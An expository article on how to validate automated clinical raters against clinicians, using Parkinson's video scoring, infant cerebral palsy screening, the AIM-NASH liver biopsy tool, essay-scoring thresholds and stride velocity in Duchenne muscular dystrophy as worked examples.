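**Developers should fix the model and the cut-off before they open the test data.** When Segado and colleagues chose the cut-off that performed best on the test infants, the software wrongly flagged 16 of 167 infants with normal ratings. With a cut-off chosen beforehand on separate infants, it wrongly flagged 41 of 167. Reporting only the first result would have understated the false alarms by more than half. The number of correctly flagged infants hardly changed, from 10 of 19 with the first cut-off to 11 of 19 with the second.

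**Clinicians shouldn't see the software's output, and whoever trims or rejects the videos shouldn't see the clinicians' scores.** Han and colleagues broke part of this rule when they tested whether their software could tell if medication had improved a patient's gait. Three experts judged 19 patients in three rounds. They first saw unlabelled videos, then learned which video was "on" medication, and finally also received stride length, walking speed and arm swing computed from the tracking data. For the 12 patients whose 0–4 score hadn't changed, the experts' final-round judgments were the reference. The experts then knew which video to expect improvement in, and they had seen numbers derived from the same tracking data that the software used. Both could inflate the agreement between the experts and the software.

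Reporting agreement for every item as well as the total can reveal weaknesses that the total hides. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Video-based Machine Rating Model for MDS-UPDRS III in Parkinson’s disease*, scored all of Part III from videos of 149 patients, including rigidity, which they estimated from how the patients moved. The ICC for the total was 0.91, with a mean absolute error of about 4 points, but only half of the 22 item models had an ICC above 0.75, and four were below 0.60. Agreement was higher for the total because an error of +1 on one item can cancel an error of −1 on another.

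Item accuracy can mislead too. Many researchers count a score as acceptable if it is within one point of the clinician's. In the dataset of Zarrat Ehsan and colleagues, clinicians gave 1, 2 or 3 to about 90% of the videos, so a program that gave every video a 2 would score about 90% of them acceptably.

**Researchers should report the offset for each site and count the recordings the software could not score.** An average offset near zero can hide large offsets in opposite directions at different clinics. Han and colleagues excluded seven people because the tracking program could not follow them in loose black clothing. The software correctly scored 20 of the 25 people in the test set (80%). If it were equally accurate for everyone it could track, and the seven failures counted as errors, about 76% of those who completed the walk properly would have received a correct score. The drop would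 be larger in patients' homes if poor lighting or bad camera angles caused more failures.

### KELVIN and the five-site study

An early direct comparison involved KELVIN, a commercial video platform. In a 2022 study in the *Journal of Parkinson's Disease*, Sibley, Girges and colleagues had two experienced raters score 22 patients at the same time. KELVIN scored two sets of video of the same examinations on seven items.

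| ICC | Off medication | On medication |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician with clinician | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| KELVIN with itself, across two sets of video | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| KELVIN with clinicians | 0.84 | 0.31 |

Sibley and colleagues concluded from the first two rows that KELVIN's consistency was "not far short" of that of experienced raters. The third row matters more for validity, and it shows that the software agreed well with clinicians when patients were off medication but poorly when they were on it. The researchers suspect the poor agreement was due to dyskinesia, the involuntary writhing movements that levodopa can cause, which a tracking program may confuse with the movement it is meant to measure. A narrower spread of severity among treated patients could also have lowered the ICC. These explanations are hard to separate with only 22 patients. Either way, a clinic couldn't use KELVIN's scores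 to judge how well patients were doing on medication, which they are taking at most routine appointments.

Morinan and colleagues, several of whom worked for the company behind KELVIN, then ran a much larger study at five sites in Britain and the United States. Fifteen assessors rated patients during the examination, four of the sites did so as part of routine care, and nobody hand-picked the videos. For the 0–40 total, the ICC was 0.74 across 949 assessments. The software scored about one point too high on average, but the sites differed:

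| Site | Clinicians' average | Software's average | Offset | ICC (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University College London, movement centre | 11.4 | 11.3 | −0.1 | 0.74 (0.70–0.77) |
| St George's, London | 15.7 | 19.4 | +3.7 | 0.67 (0.34–0.81) |
| University College London, dementia centre | 7.2 | 9.9 | +2.7 | 0.36 (0.17–0.52) |
| Baylor College of Medicine | 15.2 | 16.2 | +1.0 | 0.68 (0.55–0.79) |
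| University of California San Francisco | 20.3 | 19.2 | −1.1 | 0.71 (0.53–0.83) |

The researchers describe agreement as similar at four of the sites because each site's interval includes 0.74. This is a weak test because the interval for St George's starts at 0.34, which means the data there are also compatible with poor agreement. The software scored patients at that site nearly four points too high.

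Agreement was clearly worse at the dementia centre, where patients had milder disease, most were taking medication, and trained researchers rated them instead of clinicians. The software also can't score below 0, so any error for a patient with no visible problem must be upward, and these errors add up across ten ratings. This matters because researchers would like to use the software in early Parkinson's, the stage at which many trials of drugs to slow the disease recruit patients.

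For single items, 86% of the software's scores were within one point of the clinician's. Balanced accuracy, the share of correct answers averaged across the five possible scores, was 45%, compared with 20% for guessing. The software's scores clearly contained some information about severity, but they were often wrong.

### Video scoring in 2025 and 2026

Later teams have improved parts of the design. Han and colleagues tested their software only on people whose data had not been used to train it, and used the majority rating of three experts as the reference. The software got five of 25 test participants wrong, each by one point, while the experts individually got three, eight and three wrong. The researchers describe this as comparable to clinical specialists. The comparison may favour the experts, because each expert's own rating counted towards the majority. But with only 25 test participants,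 the 95% confidence interval around the software's 80% accuracy runs from about 59% to 93%, so it could be much worse than the experts or somewhat better. All the participants also came from one hospital in Tianjin, China.

The medication results are less impressive than they look. The software correctly identified the direction of change in 14 of 19 patients. Among the seven whose gait score changed, it was right about six, and the researchers note that it beat all three experts. But six of the seven had improved, so anyone who assumed that medication always helps would also have been right about six.

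Zarrat Ehsan and colleagues ran three earlier finger-tapping methods and their own on their own videos, always testing on patients the model hadn't seen. The best earlier method reached 49% accuracy, against 56% for theirs. They had to rebuild two of the earlier methods from published descriptions, which may have put those two at a disadvantage, but this is still more informative than comparing accuracy figures from papers that used different patients. They also tried their software on a separate dataset of 11 patients, where it classified 13 of 22 videos correctly, compared with the 11 it would have got by always choosing the most common class.

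Another group of researchers now measures movement directly instead of trying to predict the clinician's score. University of Florida's *VisionMD* (2025) describes free software that measures the speed, size and regularity of movements in ordinary clinical videos. Lange, Guarin and colleagues (2025), in *Computer vision uncovers three fundamental dimensions of levodopa-responsive motor improvement*, applied the software to 1,242 videos of 154 patients, filmed over 13 years. After levodopa, average finger-tapping speed rose by 16% and tapping frequency by 13%, while amplitude rose by only 4%, which was not significant after correction for multiple tests. A single 0–4 score would not have shown that difference. These results are averages across patients, and Lange and colleagues say that use in individual patients still needs prospective testing.

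Some of the same researchers have begun to work on decisions for individual patients. In *StimVision* (Lange, Köberle and colleagues, 2026), 15 patients with deep brain stimulation repeatedly opened and closed one hand while clinicians tried different stimulation settings. The software combined 23 movement features into an improvement score and ranked the settings for each patient. Higher improvement scores went with better clinician ratings, which is encouraging. The researchers also report that the best setting scored significantly higher than the second best, but this is weak evidence that it was better, because the top score in any ranking is at least as high as the next one, even if the scores are pure noise. Recording each setting twice and checking whether the same one ranks first would be more convincing. The study also didn't test whether patients do better on the software's choice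 than on a clinician's, and the ranking doesn't account for side effects such as slurred speech.

Data for larger comparisons now exist. *More Motion Is Not Always Better Motion* (2026) uses CARE-PD, a collection of nine sets of walking recordings from different sites. Four of the sets include clinicians' gait scores, covering 2,950 walks. Software often does worse on data from a site it wasn't trained on. Researchers could train a model on three of the scored sets and test it on the fourth to see whether it had merely learned the habits of the clinics in its training data.

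### A preregistered study of infant videos

The most carefully designed study here is about infants and cerebral palsy, a lifelong movement disorder caused by abnormal brain development or early brain injury. Doctors usually diagnose it between 6 and 24 months, but trained clinicians can spot infants at high risk earlier using the general movements assessment. They watch a video of a baby lying on its back at about three to four months and look for small, continuous "fidgety" movements. If these are missing and a brain scan is also abnormal, the baby will very probably develop cerebral palsy.

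Segado and colleagues tried to predict that clinical rating from video. They preregistered the study, meaning they publicly recorded their choices before seeing the results, and the order in which they worked is worth copying.

Clinicians at the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia filmed 1,053 infants on phones and tablets as part of normal care, taking one video of a minute or two of each infant. Two clinicians independently rated each video, and a third helped when they disagreed. The raters worked separately from the people building the software. The researchers excluded 122 infants for medical reasons such as sedation or recent surgery. They also excluded six with abnormal fidgety movements, because that was too few to learn from. Of the remaining 925 infants, 99 had no fidgety movements.

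The researchers set aside data from 186 infants as a "lock-box", which they would use only once, before they had even chosen a tracking program. They used data from 646 other infants for training and 93 for checking progress. To choose a tracking program, they asked trained clinicians whether they could carry out the assessment by watching only the moving stick figure it produced. This is a sensible test because a model can't recover movements that the tracking has lost. The researchers computed 38 features that clinicians had helped select in advance, describing the position, speed, acceleration, symmetry and variability of the arms and legs. An automated search then chose the model, which left the researchers less room to adjust it until the results looked good. They registered the finished model in June 2024 and only then ran it on the lock-box data.

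The model's AUC on the lock-box set was 0.77. It had averaged 0.73 in repeated tests on the other infants, so there is no sign of overfitting. But the lock-box set contained only 19 infants without fidgety movements, so the 95% interval is wide, roughly 0.64 to 0.90 by a standard approximation. The team had registered every important choice except the cut-off, which they say they will register next time.

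Other teams have reported much higher figures, and some of their software may well be better. Segado and colleagues averaged movements over long stretches of video and smoothed the tracking data, which could remove the small rolls of wrists and ankles that clinicians look for. They also left out features aimed at fidgety movements so that the method could be used at other ages. But they couldn't get working copies of most rival programs, and the one they could test did much worse than theirs on the same infants. I would trust their 0.77 more than an untested 0.9, meaning that another team repeating the work at a similar hospital should get a similar figure.

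### Predicting a rating or a diagnosis

Even a perfect score in that study would mean only that the software agreed with the clinicians, including when they were wrong. Parents want to know whether their child will have cerebral palsy, and to test whether the software can predict that, researchers have to wait to see which children are diagnosed.

For *The 5000 Babies Project*, Alfano, Tinsley and colleagues (2026) filmed infants up to six months old at 38 clinics, then waited until the children were at least two to check their medical records. Of 930 infants, 42 had a diagnosis of cerebral palsy. The best models reached a median AUC of 0.82, with a sensitivity of about 80% and a specificity of 71%.

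It would be a mistake to conclude from 0.82 and 0.77 that diagnosis is easier to predict than the clinicians' rating. Alfano and colleagues call their work a feasibility study, and several parts of the design probably raised the result:

- They had no separate test set. They tried 19 sets of features and reported the best, using the same data to choose it and to measure its performance. Each round of testing involved only about 21 infants.
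- Staff picked out the most informative 90 seconds of each video. Without that step, the best median AUC was 0.69. The paper describes these as the seconds that "supported the associated class label", and doesn't say whether the staff knew the diagnosis when they chose them.
- They compared infants with cerebral palsy only with infants who had no known diagnosis. That left out 231 infants with other conditions that can affect movement, who are presumably the hardest to tell apart from those with cerebral palsy.

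The researchers also trained and tested on equal numbers of infants with and without cerebral palsy. This doesn't affect the AUC much, but it makes the sensitivity and specificity easy to misread. In a balanced group, about 73% of the infants the software flagged would have cerebral palsy. Among the study's 42 infants with cerebral palsy and 657 without a diagnosis, the software would flag about 34 correctly and 191 wrongly, so the share would fall to 15%. In the general population, where Alfano and colleagues put the rate of cerebral palsy at 1.6 per 1,000 births, the share would be below 1%.

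A better study would test the fixed software and the clinicians' original ratings against the same outcome, and see whether the software picks up anything the clinicians missed. The infants in Segado and colleagues' lock-box are now old enough for many of them to have a diagnosis, so the researchers could do this if they could obtain those records. However, doctors probably watch children with a worrying early rating more closely and may therefore diagnose them sooner, which would complicate the comparison.

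### Groups and individual patients

The five-site study allows a rough estimate of how far off the software can be for one person. In 84% of assessments, the software's total was within 7.7 points of the clinician's on a 40-point scale. If the differences follow a bell curve, their standard deviation is about 5.4 points, and the limits of agreement run from about 10 points below the clinician's score to 12 points above it. For comparison, the average score at the site with the most severe patients was 13 points higher than at the site with the mildest. Some of the scatter comes from the clinicians, since only one rated each video and, as Chakraborty and colleagues found, even experts often disagree. But a neurologist looking at one patient's score can't tell whether an error in it comes from the software or the clinician.

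Automated scores are much better suited to comparing groups than to assessing individual patients. In a trial with 100 patients in each arm, scatter of this size adds a standard error of only about 0.8 points to the difference between the arms, and a constant offset cancels out. But the offsets in the five-site study varied by clinic, so a trial would need to randomize patients within each clinic. Otherwise, one arm could end up with more patients from a clinic where the software scores high.

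The software also scores mild patients' symptoms as more severe than they are. Suppose a drug reduces the true score from 12 to 7, and the software scores the 12 correctly but gives 9 instead of 7. The trial would then understate the drug's benefit, reporting an improvement of 3 points instead of 5.

I think the evidence supports using video scores to compare groups of patients, at least as a secondary measure alongside clinicians' ratings, in patients similar to those already studied. It doesn't yet support changing an individual patient's treatment because of a video score, though a score could still prompt the neurologist to look again at a recording. The risk is more serious with infants, because a falsely reassuring result could delay treatment during the months when it may help most. At the cut-off chosen in advance, Segado and colleagues' software missed eight of the 19 infants whom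 clinicians had identified, so a baby with a low score would still need to be seen by a trained assessor.

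## Setting the pass mark for an automated rater

Before they see the results, researchers should choose a rule for deciding whether software agrees with clinicians well enough. Many use existing labels for ranges of scores. *Can an artificial intelligence powered software reliably assess pelvic radiographs?* counts an ICC of 0.75 or more as good and 0.9 or more as excellent. *Inter- and Intraobserver Variability in Bowel Preparation Scoring for Colon Capsule Endoscopy* gives two competing sets of labels for kappa and calls one of them "equally arbitrary". A kappa of 0.35 is "poor" in one set and "fair" in the other.

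The labels have worse problems than inconsistency. An ICC depends on how much the patients differ, as the invented example of an 8-point error showed. A fixed label also doesn't account for how well clinicians agree on the same task. The trained assessors who scored infants' movements had an ICC of 0.56 with one another, so they would have failed a minimum of 0.75. Three neurologists rating finger tapping reached 0.88, and software that only just passed 0.75 on that task could be much worse than any of them. The label "good" also doesn't show what happens to the patients whom the software rates wrongly.

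### A minimum based on the harm of an error

An alternative is to calculate the largest error that would be acceptable for the clinical decision. Suppose a clinic reviews medication when the Part III total reaches 35, and its neurologists will accept missing at most 5% of patients whose true total is 40. If the software's errors are normally distributed around zero, 5% of them fall more than 1.645 standard deviations below zero. The largest acceptable standard deviation is therefore 5 ÷ 1.645, or about 3.0 points. With a standard deviation of 6 points, the clinic would miss about 20% of these patients. If the software also scored 2 points too low on average, the margin would shrink from 5 points to 3, and the largest acceptable standard deviation would fall to 1.8 points.

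This gives a pass mark in points, which a neurologist can argue with. But someone still has to choose the 5% and the 40, and the right choice is rarely obvious. In *Equivalence of Anteroposterior and Frog-Leg Lateral Radiographs in Measuring Acetabular Index*, which compares two X-ray views for measuring the slope of a child's hip socket, the researchers chose a margin of 3 degrees by consensus among themselves.

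The clinicians' own errors also add to the differences between their ratings and the software's. If the software's errors have a standard deviation of 3 points, the clinicians' have one of 4, and the two are independent, the differences will have a standard deviation of √(3² + 4²), or 5. Acceptable software could therefore appear to fail. Researchers can subtract the clinicians' share of the variance if they have repeated ratings, or they can instead test whether the software does as well as the clinicians.

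### Non-inferiority to individual clinicians

In a non-inferiority test, a panel of clinicians provides the reference ratings. Researchers measure how well the software and individual clinicians outside the panel each agree with those ratings, then subtract the clinicians' agreement from the software's. They fix a margin in advance, which is the largest shortfall they will accept. The software passes if the whole 95% confidence interval for the difference lies above the negative of that margin.

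In an invented example, the margin is 0.10, the software's kappa with the panel is 0.60, and the clinicians' average is 0.63. The standard error of the difference is 0.03 with 600 patients and 0.06 with 150, because standard errors shrink with the square root of the sample size.

| Patients | Difference in kappa | 95% interval | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | −0.03 | −0.09 to +0.03 | Pass |
| 150 | −0.03 | −0.15 to +0.09 | Fail |

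The software is equally good in both studies. The smaller study fails because it can't rule out a shortfall of 0.15, though it also can't rule out that the software is better than the clinicians. Even 600 patients is rather few, because if the true difference is −0.03, a team would need about 1,160 for a 90% chance of passing. On the same scaling, the 25 test participants in the gait study by Han and colleagues would give an interval extending about 0.29 either side of the estimate.

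In a very large study, by contrast, software can pass even though the results show it is worse than the clinicians. With 6,000 patients and a difference of −0.08, the interval would run from about −0.10 to −0.06, just inside the margin. The result therefore depends almost entirely on the margin, and a margin of 0.10 is a meaningful pass mark only if the team can explain why a loss that size is harmless.

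### AIM-NASH

Regulators in Europe and the United States have accepted one AI rater, AIM-NASH, on evidence of this kind. Its developer, PathAI (2025), now calls it AIM-MASH AI Assist because NASH, a severe form of fatty liver disease, is now called MASH. The software scores liver biopsies. Much as with movement, experts rate these by eye on a short ordered scale and often disagree. In drug trials, pathologists score four features of a biopsy: fat (steatosis, 0–3), inflammation within the liver lobules (0–3), swollen and damaged liver cells (ballooning, 0–2), and scarring (fibrosis, 0–4). Trials use these scores to decide who can enter and whether the drug worked.

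The European Medicines Agency's *Qualification opinion for Artificial Intelligence-Based Measurement of Non-alcoholic Steatohepatitis Histology* (2025) gives the fullest account of the evidence. The software uses one set of neural networks to label each pixel of the biopsy image and a second set to turn the pattern of labels into scores. The developers trained the first set on 116,346 annotations by 76 pathologists and the second on scores from ten. They tested the software on two sets of biopsies kept out of training, then locked it so that later studies would all test a finished product. The lock allowed small repairs. The version number changed several times, and the company classed each change as low-risk.

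Two liver pathologists scored each biopsy to set the reference score. When they differed, a third scored it as tiebreaker without being told about the disagreement. Two such panels split the biopsies between them. Other pathologists then read the biopsies individually, with at least three readings per biopsy. The researchers used linearly weighted kappas to compare the automated rater's agreement with the panel to the individual pathologists' agreement with the panel, with a non-inferiority margin of 0.10.

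The company gave two reasons for that margin. The first is that the usual verbal labels for kappa cover bands 0.2 wide, and 0.10 is half a band, but this is weak because it again relies on arbitrary labels. The second reason is better, because it rests on how much experts differ. When three expert pathologists scored the same biopsies, the best and worst pairs differed in kappa by 0.10 for fibrosis, 0.15 for ballooning and 0.18 for steatosis, so a shortfall of 0.10 is no larger than the difference a trial might get by choosing other experts. For inflammation, however, the difference was only 0.08, which is smaller than the margin. Neither reason is based on how a loss of 0.10 would affect a trial's result.

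The first large study tested the software alone on 607 biopsy samples. The software passed on all four features, but only narrowly on steatosis, where the difference was −0.045 and the interval ran from −0.095 to +0.006. It would have failed there with a margin of 0.09. It also narrowly failed on steatosis (p = 0.052) when PathAI assumed that every missing pathologist reading would have matched the panel, according to the company's *Follow-up Qualification List of Issues Response* (2023).

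The main study tested the software as trials would use it, with a pathologist reviewing its scores. The researchers had calculated that they needed 1,424 samples and enrolled 1,501 from three drug trials. Six pathologists worked with the software, and eight read samples without it.

| Feature | Kappa with panel, pathologist using AIM-NASH | Kappa with panel, individual pathologists | Difference (95% interval) |
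|---|---|---|---|
| Steatosis | 0.677 | 0.674 | 0.003 (−0.026 to 0.038) |
| Fibrosis | 0.653 | 0.645 | 0.008 (−0.026 to 0.039) |
| Inflammation | 0.419 | 0.297 | 0.123 (0.069 to 0.173) |
| Ballooning | 0.563 | 0.414 | 0.150 (0.104 to 0.194) |

AIM-NASH was therefore non-inferior to an individual pathologist on steatosis and fibrosis, and superior on inflammation and ballooning, the two features on which pathologists disagree most. "Superior" means that its scores were closer to the panel's than an individual pathologist's were.

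The result for inflammation depends heavily on the comparison group. In the first study, the software alone had a kappa of 0.412, almost the same as in the second, but the individual pathologists had 0.402 and the software was not superior. The pathologists in the second study did worse. EMA questioned this and accepted the company's explanation that the second dataset was larger and more varied. Any non-inferiority result can shift this way, so a validation team should choose its comparison clinicians as carefully as its panel.

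Some secondary results were weaker. The difference in how well readers separated patients with little or no scarring (stages 0 and 1) from the rest was −0.042, with an interval extending down to −0.129, which is outside the non-inferiority margin. Under 1% of the samples were at stage 0. The smallest of the three trials, in patients with cirrhosis, also failed to show non-inferiority on steatosis and fibrosis when analysed alone. EMA attributed this to the low numbers, as in the invented example. That is plausible, but it is still unknown whether non-inferiority holds for patients with cirrhosis.

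When three sites scanned the same slides, the software's scores matched 85% to 91% of the time, compared with 45% to 70% for pairs of pathologists. The company had aimed to show agreement above 85%, but could do so only for ballooning.

### What the regulators accepted

EMA's committee for human medicines adopted its opinion on AIM-NASH on 27 February 2025. The FDA (2025) announced its own qualification of the tool on 8 December 2025, calling it the first AI drug development tool it had qualified.

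Both limited its use to helping a pathologist score biopsies in MASH trials, and the pathologist must look at the slide and accept or reject every score. EMA also specified one scanner, the Aperio AT2, and qualified only the locked version of the software. A major change may require qualification again.

The pathologist's check on the software is loose. In the proposed workflow, the pathologist accepts the software's score if it is within one point of their own, and the biopsy goes to a second pathologist only if the gap is two points. EMA reports one-point disagreements with the software in 15% to 22% of cases and two-point disagreements in less than 2%. Yet one point can decide a trial's result. In the phase 3 trial of resmetirom, a MASH drug, one of the two main outcomes was an improvement of at least one stage in fibrosis. The pathologist's review also barely changed the software's agreement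 with the panel. Kappa for fibrosis was 0.653 with the review and 0.636 without it, and kappa for the other three features differed by 0.003 or less.

Trials often use a panel to score biopsies, and one pathologist using AIM-NASH would replace the whole panel. Matching an individual pathologist is therefore too easy a test, because a panel's combined score contains less error than one person's. EMA raised this, and the company responded by combining the individual readings into a second panel. AIM-NASH agreed with the original panel slightly less well than the second panel did, but the difference was within the margin. That analysis was exploratory, but it would have made a better main test. In movement scoring too, software should have to match whatever it will replace, whether that is one neurologist in a clinic or a trial's panel of video raters.

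### Replacing one rater

A third kind of test needs no reference panel. Researchers measure how well clinicians agree with one another, replace one clinician's ratings with the software's, and measure agreement again. If agreement hardly falls, the software is interchangeable with a clinician. *MRI of non-specific low back pain and/or lumbar radiculopathy* uses this method to compare two scanning protocols, and recommends it where researchers can't obtain a reference standard. *Automated bone age assessment in a German pediatric cohort* applies a version of it to software that estimates a child's skeletal maturity from an X-ray.

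Researchers who use language models to label data have developed similar tests. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a procedure that needs only a modest set of human-labelled examples, but the same people must label all of them. *AltRA-Test* (2026) removes that requirement, so it suits clinical datasets in which different clinicians rated different patients. It repeatedly resamples the items, draws a fixed number of human ratings for each, replaces one with the model's, and tests whether agreement in the mixed panel is non-inferior to that in the all-human panel. About 100 items are often enough for this test.

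The size of the panel affects how strict such a test is. Suppose agreement is the average kappa over all pairs of raters. In a panel of *k* raters, the software takes part in 2 out of every *k* pairs, so:

*Fall in panel agreement = (clinician–clinician kappa − software–clinician kappa) × 2 ÷ k*

Suppose clinicians agree with each other at 0.60 and with the software at 0.45. Replacing one clinician with the software then lowers the panel's average pairwise agreement by 0.10 in a panel of three, but by only 0.04 in a panel of seven. If the largest acceptable drop is 0.05, the same software fails with the smaller panel and passes with the larger one. Researchers therefore need to set the margin for a particular panel size, or directly compare agreement between clinicians with agreement between clinicians and the software.

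*Evaluating Large Language Model–Based Automated Scoring*, a paper on software that marks medical students' interviews with a simulated patient, argues that automated scores should fall within the range of acceptable human variation. This approach is attractive because it accounts for disagreement among clinicians. It is reasonable when the clinicians are good raters, but when they agree poorly, the software's scores can easily fall within their range, and a pass shows only that the software is no worse than an unreliable method.

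### Thresholds from essay scoring

Testing companies have been replacing human raters for much longer. Their usual thresholds come from a 2012 paper by Williamson and colleagues, which Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues (2023), in *Exploration of the Proportional Reduction in Mean-Squared Error for Evaluating Automated Scores*, summarise:

- a quadratic weighted kappa or correlation of at least 0.70 between software and human scores
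- a kappa less than 0.10 below the one between two humans
- an average difference of less than 0.15 standard deviations

The 0.70 pass mark is another fixed standard, chosen because its square is about 0.5, which means the software accounts for roughly half the variation in scores. It assumes quadratic weights, which usually give higher kappas than the linear weights used in the AIM-NASH studies, so the two sets of kappas aren't comparable.

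The other two thresholds transfer well. The second is close to the AIM-NASH margin, although testing companies often apply it to the estimate alone, without a confidence interval. The third detects offsets, which the first may miss. In the invented example from the first section, the software that added 8 points to everyone's total had a "good" ICC, but it was off by about half a standard deviation, more than three times the limit.

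Clinics could also borrow safeguards from automated test scoring. Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration* describes the scoring of 9.7 million answers in reading and writing tests. Software alone scored about 72% of them. Human raters scored a random sample of about 10%, plus answers that looked unusual or had low-confidence software scores. The raters didn't see the software's scores, and theirs were final. The random sample lets the agency check accuracy every day. A clinic that did the same with videos would learn about a fault within weeks instead of at the next validation study.

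The tolerance for error on a single item doesn't transfer from educational testing to clinical decisions that rest on one item. Casabianca and colleagues added noise to the automated scores for one writing question and recalculated the results of 11,532 students. With enough noise to cut kappa from 0.90 to 0.57, 97% of students still got the same overall performance level as with human scoring. On a shortened test, in which the question was worth 9% of the points instead of 5%, 90% did. If a clinic changes a patient's medication because of one finger-tapping score, there are no other items to offset an error in that score.

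For movement scores, the most defensible rule probably combines these approaches by requiring the software to be non-inferior to whoever it will replace and separately limiting its offset to a number of points based on the decision. The software should meet both criteria at the scores where the decision changes. AIM-NASH passed on fibrosis overall but did not pass at the boundary between stages 1 and 2, and only the boundary result would matter to a clinic with a threshold there.

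### When the whole panel is wrong

All the tests based on agreement are open to the objection that software can pass by copying a bias the clinicians share.

Software that copies a bias clinicians share can agree with them more closely than software that measures severity perfectly. Suppose each clinician's score is the sum of the true severity, a habit shared by all the clinicians, and that clinician's own random error, with variances of 1.0, 0.3 and 0.7 and no correlation among the three. Two clinicians' scores then correlate at 1.3 ÷ 2.0, or 0.65. Software that outputs the true severity correlates with a clinician at 1 ÷ √2.0, or 0.71, and software that outputs the true severity plus the shared habit correlates at √(1.3 ÷ 2.0), or 0.81. Both would pass, because both figures exceed the correlation between clinicians. Comparing the software with the average of three clinicians' scores raises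 the two figures to 0.81 and 0.92, so a larger panel doesn't solve the problem.

More sophisticated statistics don't correct for bias that human raters share. Casabianca and colleagues study a measure of how well software predicts the "true score", which removes random rater error from the comparison. It can reveal weaknesses that kappa misses. One essay question had a kappa of 0.86 but a value of only 0.25 on this measure, where 1 is perfect. But they define the true score as the average of the scores human raters would give, so it includes any bias those raters share.

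This objection applies to AIM-NASH. The pathologists who trained its scoring software and those who read individually for comparison all came from PathAI's own network. During training, the software estimated how far each pathologist tended to score high or low, and it leaves those individual tendencies out of its final scores. A tendency shared by all ten would remain. PathAI acknowledges that the reference depends on who sits on the panel, since two conservative pathologists may agree on lower ballooning scores than two less conservative ones. In a side study, one of three pathologists counted a type of cell as ballooned that the other two and the software did not, and measuring agreement can't establish who was right.

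If the bias is the same for every biopsy, it largely cancels out when a trial compares two groups, but not when a score decides who gets into the trial. Compared with individual pathologists, those using AIM-NASH correctly identified more of the patients whom the panel had placed at fibrosis stages 2 and 3, but were worse at excluding patients at other stages.

As with levodopa, the best available check is whether the scores respond to an effective treatment. The company rescored several completed trials with the software alone. In the phase 3 resmetirom trial, both the software's and the pathologists' scores showed a clear benefit. In an earlier resmetirom trial, the software's scores showed that 41% of treated patients and 19% on placebo had improved by at least two points on the combined score for fat, inflammation and ballooning, compared with 56% and 26% according to the trial's main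 pathologist. In a trial of another drug, pegbelfermin, only the software's scores showed a significant effect. EMA was reassured that results shifted in both directions, which is evidence against the software favouring drugs in general. This doesn't show whether the software or the pathologists were right about pegbelfermin.

A movement-scoring team can add an inexpensive check by asking a second panel, trained at another centre, to rate the same videos. A scoring habit specific to the first centre would appear as a consistent difference between the panels' scores, but this check would not detect a habit that neurologists everywhere share.

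## Showing that a score detects change that matters to patients

The comparisons so far test whether software and clinicians agree about a patient on one occasion. Doctors adjusting a treatment and researchers testing a drug usually want to know whether the patient has got better or worse since last time, and good agreement on one occasion is weak evidence that a score can detect this. A program that stored each patient's first score and returned it at every later visit would never detect any change. Yet its scores would be perfectly repeatable, and six months later they would still correlate well with clinicians' scores, because patients differ from one another far more than most of them change in that time.

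One digital measure, the walking speed of boys with Duchenne muscular dystrophy, has an unusually full public record on this problem. In 2023 it became the first digital measure that the EMA accepted as the main outcome of a drug trial.

### Stride velocity in Duchenne muscular dystrophy

Duchenne muscular dystrophy is an inherited disease that affects about 1 in 5,000 boys. Their muscles weaken from early childhood, and most need a wheelchair by the age of 10 to 12. Trials in boys who can still walk have mostly relied on the six-minute walk test, in which a boy walks back and forth between two cones as fast as he can without running while an examiner measures the distance. That distance depends partly on whether he is tired from the journey and whether he feels like trying, and some children walk much further if someone offers them a reward.

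Stride velocity 95th centile (SV95C) comes from a sensor worn on the ankle in daily life. Software reconstructs the ankle's path, calculates the speed of every stride, and reports the speed that only the fastest 5% of strides exceed. The average SV95C was about 1.6 metres per second (m/s) in boys with Duchenne and 2.6 m/s in healthy children.

The sensor's developer, the French company Sysnav, first proposed five walking measures. The European Medicines Agency's *Qualification opinion on stride velocity 95th centile as a secondary endpoint* (2019) includes results for all five, which show why agreement with the six-minute walk alone would have been a poor way to choose among them. In 45 boys, the 95th centile of stride *length* correlated more strongly with the six-minute walk than SV95C did (rank correlations of 0.68 and 0.54). But when Sysnav followed boys over time, stride length fell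 by only 2.4%, while SV95C fell by 8.5%. SV95C is noisier, with a typical variability of 4.4% against 2.2% for stride length after 180 hours of recording, but its decline was still nearly twice its variability. The decline in stride length was barely larger than its variability.

In that opinion, EMA accepted SV95C as a secondary (supporting) endpoint for boys aged five and over. It called SV95C promising as a primary endpoint but wanted more evidence first. Sysnav had followed only 31 boys for six months and 11 for a year. The agency asked for more patients, longer follow-up, more data on healthy children, stronger evidence that SV95C tracks other tests of function over time, and a better justification for the size of change that Sysnav called clinically important.

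That last request was well founded, because Sysnav had calculated its proposed figure of 0.0985 m/s from the measurement error alone. Such a figure reflects how noisy the sensor readings are, and a boy or his parents might not notice a change of that size.

### How much a stable patient's score varies

Sysnav returned with data on 125 boys with Duchenne and 66 healthy children, described in the European Medicines Agency's *Qualification Opinion for Stride velocity 95th centile as primary endpoint* (2023). Sysnav first had to establish **test–retest reliability**, the consistency of repeated measurements in patients whose condition has not changed. It compared the two halves of one month of recording in 103 boys. The ICC was 0.962, and the standard deviation (SD) between boys was 0.360 m/s.

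An ICC can't tell a doctor whether a fall of 0.15 m/s in one boy is real. For that, researchers convert it into the **standard error of measurement**, which is the typical random error in one boy's score, in the score's own units:

*Standard error of measurement = SD × √(1 − ICC) = 0.360 × √0.038 = 0.070 m/s*

The **minimal detectable change** is the smallest change that exceeds this error at a stated level of confidence. A change is the difference between two measurements that each contain error, so the error in the change is √2 times as large. At 95% confidence:

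*Minimal detectable change = 1.96 × √2 × 0.070 = 0.194 m/s*

However, the ICC of 0.962 is for "average measures". It describes the reliability of the mean of two half-months, and a single half-month is less reliable. The formula given earlier for averaging several raters works for recording periods too, and here we can run it backwards:

*Reliability of one period = 0.962 ÷ (2 − 0.962) = 0.927*

| | Mean of two half-months | One half-month |
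|---|---|---|
| ICC | 0.962 | 0.927 |
| Standard error of measurement | 0.070 m/s | 0.097 m/s |
| Minimal detectable change (95%) | 0.194 m/s | 0.270 m/s |

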